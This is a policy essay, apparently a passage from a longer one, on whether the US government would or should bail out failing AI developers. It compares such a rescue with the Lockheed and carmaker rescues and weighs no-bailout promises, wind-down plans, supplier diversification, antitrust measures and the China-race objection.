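America's lead would probably survive the loss of one developer, because three American labs were well ahead of their Chinese rivals in November 2026 and one of them, Google, doesn't depend on outside investors to stay in business. The remaining labs might move faster with the failed company's engineers and chips. But the lead would shrink if the failure scared investors away from the rest of the industry, as Anton Leicht fears, or if two of the three leaders failed together.

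It would also suffer if one lab were far ahead of the others. Gertz and Kilcrease argue that a lab whose AI could improve itself might turn a small lead into a monopoly. They call such a company "the epitome of too big to fail" because society would depend on it so heavily. Its product would be so valuable that it would have little trouble finding a buyer or a lender, but the government could not risk even a short interruption to its service and could hardly threaten to let it fail. No American lab was in that position in late 2026.

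Models that anyone can download provide some protection against an AI company's collapse. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that the research behind such models could outlast a bust and support later innovation. But the best downloadable models in late 2026 were Chinese, so they would do little to reassure officials worried about losing to China.

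### Lockheed and the carmakers

Lockheed's rescue in 1971 is the closest precedent for saving an AI developer on security grounds. Much of the company's trouble came from a civilian airliner, the L-1011 TriStar, but officials wanted to protect its military work. The government could face the same problem if an AI developer's debts from a consumer chatbot threatened a service that intelligence agencies used.

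An AI company would be easier to replace than Lockheed, which weakens the comparison. Another manufacturer would have needed years to take over Lockheed's aircraft and missile programmes, whereas several American labs offer models that can do much of the same work. Lockheed's $250 million guarantee would also be worth only about $1.9 billion in today's money. That sum would cover less than six days of OpenAI's planned capital spending, and Anthropic's commitments are more than 400 times as large. A guarantee big enough to save either company would resemble the bank rescues more than Lockheed's, and Congress would be less likely to approve it on security grounds alone.

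When the government rescued General Motors and Chrysler in 2009, the main concern was jobs. The two companies employed hundreds of thousands of people, and their collapse could have brought down parts suppliers, dealers and lenders. The government put them through bankruptcy only after an initial $25 billion failed to stop their decline. The bankruptcies took weeks, and federal support totaled about $80 billion.

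An AI developer has far fewer workers to protect than the carmakers did, and many of its suppliers are richer than it is. But the government's approach to the carmakers would still suit a failed developer better than a guarantee like Lockheed's. The developer's models could keep running while shareholders and lenders took losses, and the public would pay only for a short period of operation. The government would have to act even faster than it did in 2009, because a developer's best engineers could leave within days and many of its customers could switch to a rival almost immediately.

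## Whether government can back AI without guaranteeing companies

A government can easily promise not to rescue AI companies while they are healthy. When one is about to fail, keeping that promise could frighten investors, leave suppliers unpaid and deprive government agencies of software they rely on. Lenders know this when they set interest rates, so they may not believe the promise.

### Why a promise may not be enough

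Suppose the government promises never to bail out an AI company, lenders set their interest rates, and a company later fails. With invented numbers, letting it fail would do $200 billion of harm to the country. A rescue would cost taxpayers $60 billion, and breaking the promise would do another $40 billion of damage by encouraging other companies to take risks. Because the rescue's total of $100 billion is lower, even public-spirited officials would break the promise. Lenders can make the same calculation in advance and lend as if there were no promise.

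A more solemn promise would cost more to break, but in this example that cost would have to rise from $40 billion to more than $140 billion before officials preferred to refuse a rescue. Preparation can achieve the same result by making failure less harmful. If it cut the harm from $200 billion to $80 billion, officials would keep the promise, because breaking it would cost $100 billion, including the rescue. If it cut the harm below $60 billion, they would let the company fail even without a promise.

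Lenders can't know the harm in advance. If they think it is equally likely to be $50 billion or $200 billion, they will expect a rescue half the time. In the earlier worked example, that belief cut a risky company's interest rate from 7% to 5.5%. Reducing the worse outcome to $80 billion would return the rate to 7%.

Framing AI as a race with China makes it harder for government to avoid guaranteeing companies, because it adds possible damage to national defence to the consequences of a company's failure. In a crisis, officials would have little time to check how large that damage would be.

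### Refusing in advance

AI Now Institute's *Make Clear There Will Be No Bailout for AI Firms That Fail* proposes that Congress announce now that it will refuse bailouts. Two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, unveiled a resolution to that effect on October 28, 2026 (Luckey 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). The resolution would have Congress refuse "additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" to companies facing collapse because of stress in the AI market (Casar 2026). It applies to banks and funds as well as AI companies, and to waived rules as well as cash, so it would also rule out many covert bailouts.

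The resolution is nonbinding, and even a law banning bailouts might not hold. A later Congress can repeal it, and would be most tempted to do so in the kind of crisis the ban was meant for. On September 29, 2008, the House voted down the bank rescue. Share prices plunged, and four days later the House passed an amended version.

Casar's resolution would also have Congress support Americans harmed by a crash, which would do more to make a refusal to rescue companies believable. Ramzanali suggests expanding unemployment insurance and hiring laid-off programmers and designers to work for federal, state and local governments. Officials would have less reason to save a company if its former workers could still pay their bills. Taxpayers would pay, but the money would go to people who had lost their jobs rather than to lenders who had misjudged a risk.

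The resolution makes no obvious allowance for a company the armed forces depend on, and someone who accepts the security case would object to that. But an exception for national security would badly weaken the promise, because every large AI company would claim to qualify.

A promise is also easier to believe if breaking it would lose politicians votes. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, published in the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect, that Barack Obama's administration suffered because people thought it had rescued bankers and abandoned everyone else. They think Democrats could build a lasting majority by refusing to rescue the AI industry. Open Markets Institute points out that the 2008 bailouts were unpopular with both parties' voters and that many communities already oppose data centres. The conservative columnist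 Bolt (2026), in *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, urged Republicans to embrace a no-bailout position too.

The comparison with Obama is less convincing than it looks, because a deep recession would have hurt the party in power whatever it did about the banks, and Obama won re-election. Refusing a bailout might be popular at first, but if it made an AI crash worse, voters might oppose the decision a year later. Open Markets Institute reports that roughly 60% of Americans own shares, the highest proportion on record, so a crash would reduce many voters' retirement savings. But repaying an AI company's lenders might do little to restore those savings.

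### What the bank plans achieved

After 2008, Congress tried to limit the damage that a large bank's failure would cause. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest banks to give regulators plans for their own bankruptcy, known as "living wills". Each plan has to show how the bank could fail quickly without bringing down others, including which operations must continue and where the money to run them would come from. If a bank doesn't fix an inadequate plan, regulators can restrict its business and eventually make it sell parts of itself. In 2016 they rejected the plans of five large banks, including JPMorgan and Bank of America, and required revisions.

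Later rules required the parent companies of the biggest banks to issue long-term bonds designed to absorb losses. If such a bank failed, the bondholders would lose money while its branches and payment systems kept working. Unlike depositors, bondholders can't withdraw their money on demand, so officials can impose losses on them without starting a run.

Some evidence suggests that these measures reduced the implicit guarantee. In November 2013 the rating agency Moody's stopped counting on federal support when it rated the debt of the largest American banks' parent companies. In 2014 Congress's audit office found that the borrowing advantage these banks had enjoyed during the crisis had probably shrunk or even reversed. But in most of its models, the advantage would return if credit risk rose to 2008 levels. The guarantee therefore seems to have weakened most in calm conditions, when it matters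 least. The effect of the plans is also hard to separate from that of other reforms, such as requiring banks to have more capital.

The bank failures of March 2023 gave mixed results. Regulators protected all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors but not its shareholders or bondholders. Credit Suisse was a closer test because it was a global bank with a detailed plan for its own failure. Swiss officials chose not to use the plan and instead arranged a takeover by UBS, with public guarantees. Ramzanali cites research finding that Dodd-Frank made the American financial sector safer, but no one has yet tried using such a plan to wind down one of the largest American banks.

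A plan for an AI developer could be simpler than a bank's, because the developer has no depositors to protect. It could identify companies able to run the developer's models, keep the software ready to move to their machines, and set aside money to serve essential customers during a bankruptcy. If that service cost $2 billion a month, a three-month reserve would be $6 billion, which is what OpenAI planned to spend on capital projects about every 18 days.

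The developer's shareholders would bear most of this cost. The reserve is small, though a supporter of the security case might complain that the money in it can't buy chips. Preparing to move a model would be more worrying if it gave Chinese spies another copy to steal. The developer could reduce that risk by preparing the software in advance and transferring the model's weights only after a bankruptcy filing.

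### Keeping government services running

Agencies can also make a failure less harmful by buying from several suppliers. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 paper by Sitaraman and Pascal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy research group, is mainly concerned with the power a sole supplier has over the government, rather than with bankruptcy. Such a supplier can raise its prices, or withhold its product because its owner disagrees with official policy. The paper's example is Elon Musk, who acknowledged withholding his company's Starlink satellite service to thwart a Ukrainian attack. An agency that can switch suppliers is better protected if one withholds its product over a disagreement or goes bankrupt.

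The Pentagon's agreements with four AI developers are a good start, but four suppliers can share a weakness. If two of them rented machines from the same cloud company, one outage could interrupt both. An agency planning for continuity would need to know where each model runs. It would also need to practise switching between models, because an untested backup may not work with the agency's data or security systems.

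Ramzanali's proposed interoperability rules would make it easier to replace one company's model with another's, which would also help private customers. Agencies would pay more to test and maintain two systems, and developers would find it harder to keep customers who wanted to leave. Even if the second-best model were noticeably worse, as a security hawk might object, an agency can use the best model every day and keep another ready for emergencies.

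Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to go further with "public AI", which would include data centres, data and models that the government owns and runs alongside private ones. They also want it to hire more AI specialists, who could build systems for public purposes and judge whether contractors were overcharging. Existing programmes fall short of this. A contractor built the military's Joint Common Foundation, a platform for developing AI, and it ran on a private cloud.

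The paper's case for public AI is based on national security. Public AI would give the government an option that no executive could withdraw, and officials could direct research at problems that companies neglect because they offer little profit. It would also strengthen the government's position in negotiations with suppliers, who would know that the government could do some of the work itself.

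Building a public frontier model would be very expensive. Sitaraman and Pascal describe a $455 million budget request for an Energy Department AI initiative, which is about 1% of the estimated cost of a one-gigawatt data-centre campus. The government would also have to compete with the leading labs for engineers.

Running a model takes much less money and expertise than developing a better one. If a contract let the government run a bankrupt supplier's model on government machines, essential services could continue while a court looked for a buyer. Public data centres could therefore make a supplier's failure more tolerable long before the government had a model to rival those of OpenAI or Anthropic. Taxpayers would still pay for spare computing power, and the model would fall behind unless someone kept improving it.

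### Limiting the damage to suppliers and lenders

Continuity plans protect the people who use a model but do little for the companies that financed it. Ramzanali wants Congress to ban chipmakers and cloud companies from investing in their own customers if such deals turn out to have helped cause a crash. In the dot-com boom, the equipment makers Lucent, Nortel and Cisco provided more than $10 billion of financing to their customers. Today's suppliers often buy shares in their customers instead, so they can lose both a customer and an investment when a developer fails. By early 2026, Nvidia had invested in every major model developer not owned by a large technology company.

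Under a ban, suppliers might pay more of their profits to their shareholders. Those shareholders could still invest in AI, but many would do so through funds that hold shares in hundreds of companies, so one failure would hurt them less. Developers would have to find other backers. Anthropic's $81 billion share offering shows that a successful developer can do this, but a weaker one might struggle, especially in a falling market. A ban imposed only after a crash would also come too late to contain the first failure.

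Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* proposes using antitrust law to make companies unwind these investments before a crash. It relies on a January 2025 Federal Trade Commission staff report, which described how deals exchanging cloud services for shares tie developers to companies they might otherwise compete with. The proposal would not require a new law, but antitrust cases can take years. Forcing several companies to sell their shares at once could also set off the fall in prices that officials wanted to avoid.

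Hidden debt is easier to deal with. Ramzanali wants to make companies disclose who finances every data centre and to stop listed companies from keeping such debts off their books. At least $120 billion of data-centre debt is held in separate legal entities, including the one Meta uses in Louisiana. Meta's auditor approved its accounting but flagged it as a "critical audit matter", one that required especially difficult judgement.

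Disclosure would help investors tell which lenders were in trouble and keep trusting the others, though it would not make bad loans good. Some companies would pay more to borrow once investors saw how much they already owed. The security objection is that a public list of data centres, their owners and their users could help an attacker choose targets. Companies could give sensitive details to regulators confidentially and still publish the amounts they owed.

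Ramzanali's most drastic proposal is a version of the Glass-Steagall rules for AI. The original rules, passed in 1933, separated ordinary banking from investment banking and split J.P. Morgan & Co. in two. The AI version would stop companies that develop AI models from owning data centres, chip businesses or power plants, though they could still rent computers from anyone. Google's parent company would have to sell its cloud and chip divisions, Microsoft would spin off its Azure cloud business, and OpenAI would leave its data-centre joint ventures.

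Separation would protect the cloud services that hospitals and airports use from a failed AI project, but it would also weaken some AI labs. Google's lab is one of the most financially secure because it belongs to a rich company. It would keep the income from Google's search business but lose the company's own chips and data centres. Banking history also gives reason for doubt. The old separation would not have stopped Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns from failing, because they were investment banks without large deposit-taking businesses.

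The security objection is strongest here, because breaking up several of the country's largest companies would occupy their managers and lawyers for years, while Alibaba could keep developing its models and cloud business together. Ramzanali replies that separation has helped American technology before. Under antitrust pressure, IBM began selling software separately from its computers in 1969, which helped create the modern software industry. But IBM stayed in both businesses, and the government eventually dropped its attempt to break it up, so the example supports opening markets to competitors more than it supports forced sales.

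Ramzanali proposes that if a crash bankrupts data-centre owners anyway, national laboratories and states should buy some of the buildings cheaply and turn them into a public cloud for researchers. This would put idle chips to use and give the government the spare computing power that a continuity plan requires. It could also become a bailout of the lenders. In the earlier example of a $41 billion campus, lenders lost about $8 billion when the equipment sold for 40% of what it had cost. If the government paid 60%, they would lose about $3 billion, and lenders who expected this would charge less interest from the start.

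For this reason, Ramzanali warns public buyers not to bid up prices. They may not need to bid at all. In *What will an AI crash look like?*, Nandlall (2026) expects that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy assets cheaply after a crash, much as buyers did after the fibre-optic bust around 2000. If a government bought a data centre only when it could use it, and never paid more than private bidders would, it could benefit from low prices without protecting the lenders.

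### Mergers after a bust

If the government lets AI companies fail, the survivors could buy up their rivals and become too important to fail themselves. Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, therefore wants regulators to act before a bust. Ramzanali cites a market estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already took 88% of the revenue from general-purpose AI models in 2025. If one of them bought another, the Pentagon would lose a potential supplier, and the government would find it much harder to let the merged company fail.

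Acting early matters because mergers are hard to undo. Baer and Wheeler (2026), in *Too little, too late*, argue that enforcement after the fact can't keep up with technology markets. The Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem* gives the example of Facebook, whose acquisitions met little resistance after the 2008 crisis, when people saw technology companies as national champions in a weak economy. When the government eventually challenged those deals, a judge found that the company, now Meta, was not a monopoly. Officials who believe they are in a race with China might be just as reluctant to block a merger between AI companies.

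But blocking mergers makes the first failure more damaging, because the companies most able to run a bankrupt developer's models are its largest rivals. The same conflict arises in American banking law, which generally stops a bank from buying another if the merged bank would hold more than 10% of the country's deposits, but makes an exception when the bank for sale is failing. That exception let JPMorgan, already the largest American bank, buy First Republic in 2023. Antitrust law also makes it easier to approve the purchase of a failing company if nobody else will buy it.

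Before a company fails, regulators could decide which kinds of buyer they would prefer. A court might sell a developer's models to one company and its data centres to another, or give smaller bidders time to raise money. The creditors would bear the cost if a smaller company offered less than Google would have. They would have known about that risk if regulators had announced the policy before they made the loan.

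AEI's *In AI Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* argues against presuming that large companies harm innovation, because the hope of selling to one encourages people to start small companies. This is a good reason not to ban every acquisition, but it applies better to buying a start-up with a clever product than to merging two of the three leading labs. Princeton CITP also gives a reason to worry about the data centres. After earlier busts, many people benefited from cheap infrastructure, but today's largest cloud companies also sell AI products and could keep more of the gains.

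### Whether conditions would help China

Many people in the industry would disagree with all of this. Sitaraman and Pascal summarize the opposing view as holding that the United States must depend on its leading companies, and that anything restraining them will make the country lose to China. They trace this view to arguments like Sam Altman's in a 2024 newspaper article, where he argued that the only choices were AI led by America and its allies or AI led by authoritarian governments.

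Their reply is that companies protected from both competition and regulation become complacent and stop innovating. This argument is stronger for chips and cloud computing than for AI models, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were competing fiercely in late 2026. But the objection also treats very different proposals alike. Separating Google from its data centres could delay its research, while a continuity plan or an honest list of debts would take very little of its engineers' time.

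The objection is stronger when it concerns money. If lenders now expect a rescue, a believable refusal would raise developers' borrowing costs and leave some data centres unbuilt, which might benefit China. If Congress thinks those data centres are worth more to the country than to their owners, it can buy the computing power the government needs or offer a capped grant. Either would support construction without committing the public to repay a company's debts.

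Congress could also make support conditional on a wind-down plan and a written statement to lenders that the government will not cover their losses. The frontier companies could refuse to sell to the Pentagon on those terms, because its contracts bring in only about 1% of their revenue. They would find it harder to give up federal land and faster permits, so the government has more power to insist on the conditions there.
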